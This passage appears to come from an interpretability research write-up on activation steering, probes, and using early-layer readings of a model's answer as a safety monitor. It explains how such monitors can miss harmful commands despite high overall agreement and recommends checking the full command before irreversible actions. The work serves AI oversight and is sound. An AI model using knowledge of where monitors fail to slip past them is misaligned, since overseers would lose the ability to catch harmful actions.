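A failed attempt to steer a model at one layer is weak evidence of lock-in. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer faded within a few layers, but the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted to the output. A probe can also read information from a direction that has no control over the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe detected when an error carried through a model's written reasoning, but steering along the probe's direction at layer 21 had no more effect than steering in a random direction. *Representation Without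 Control* (2026) therefore treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

A useful report on a steering test would give the layers, the positions and the size of the push relative to the vector it is added to, and compare the result with that of a random push of the same size. The test should measure the behaviour that matters in practice and the quality of the text. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a push failed because the answer was already fixed or because the push was too small, in the wrong place or in a useless direction.

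### When to trust an early reading

How far to trust an early reading depends on the model and the task. On the QASC questions, a monitor that treated the leading letter at the hard decision layer as the final answer would rarely have been wrong about Qwen3-4B but often wrong about Llama-3.1-8B.

To set up such a monitor, an engineer can run the model normally on the kind of prompts it will face and count how often the leading answer at each layer differs from the final one. Each direction of change, such as from harmless to harmful, should be counted separately, because the early reading can have a high overall agreement rate and still be wrong in the cases that matter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 commands, 20 of them harmful, and the early reading agrees with the final choice 95% of the time. The 50 disagreements could include all 20 harmful commands.

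Some errors may be acceptable when an early reading is used to save computation or trigger steering in the same pass. Before an irreversible action, the software can instead wait for the complete command and check that, since the remaining layers take only milliseconds.
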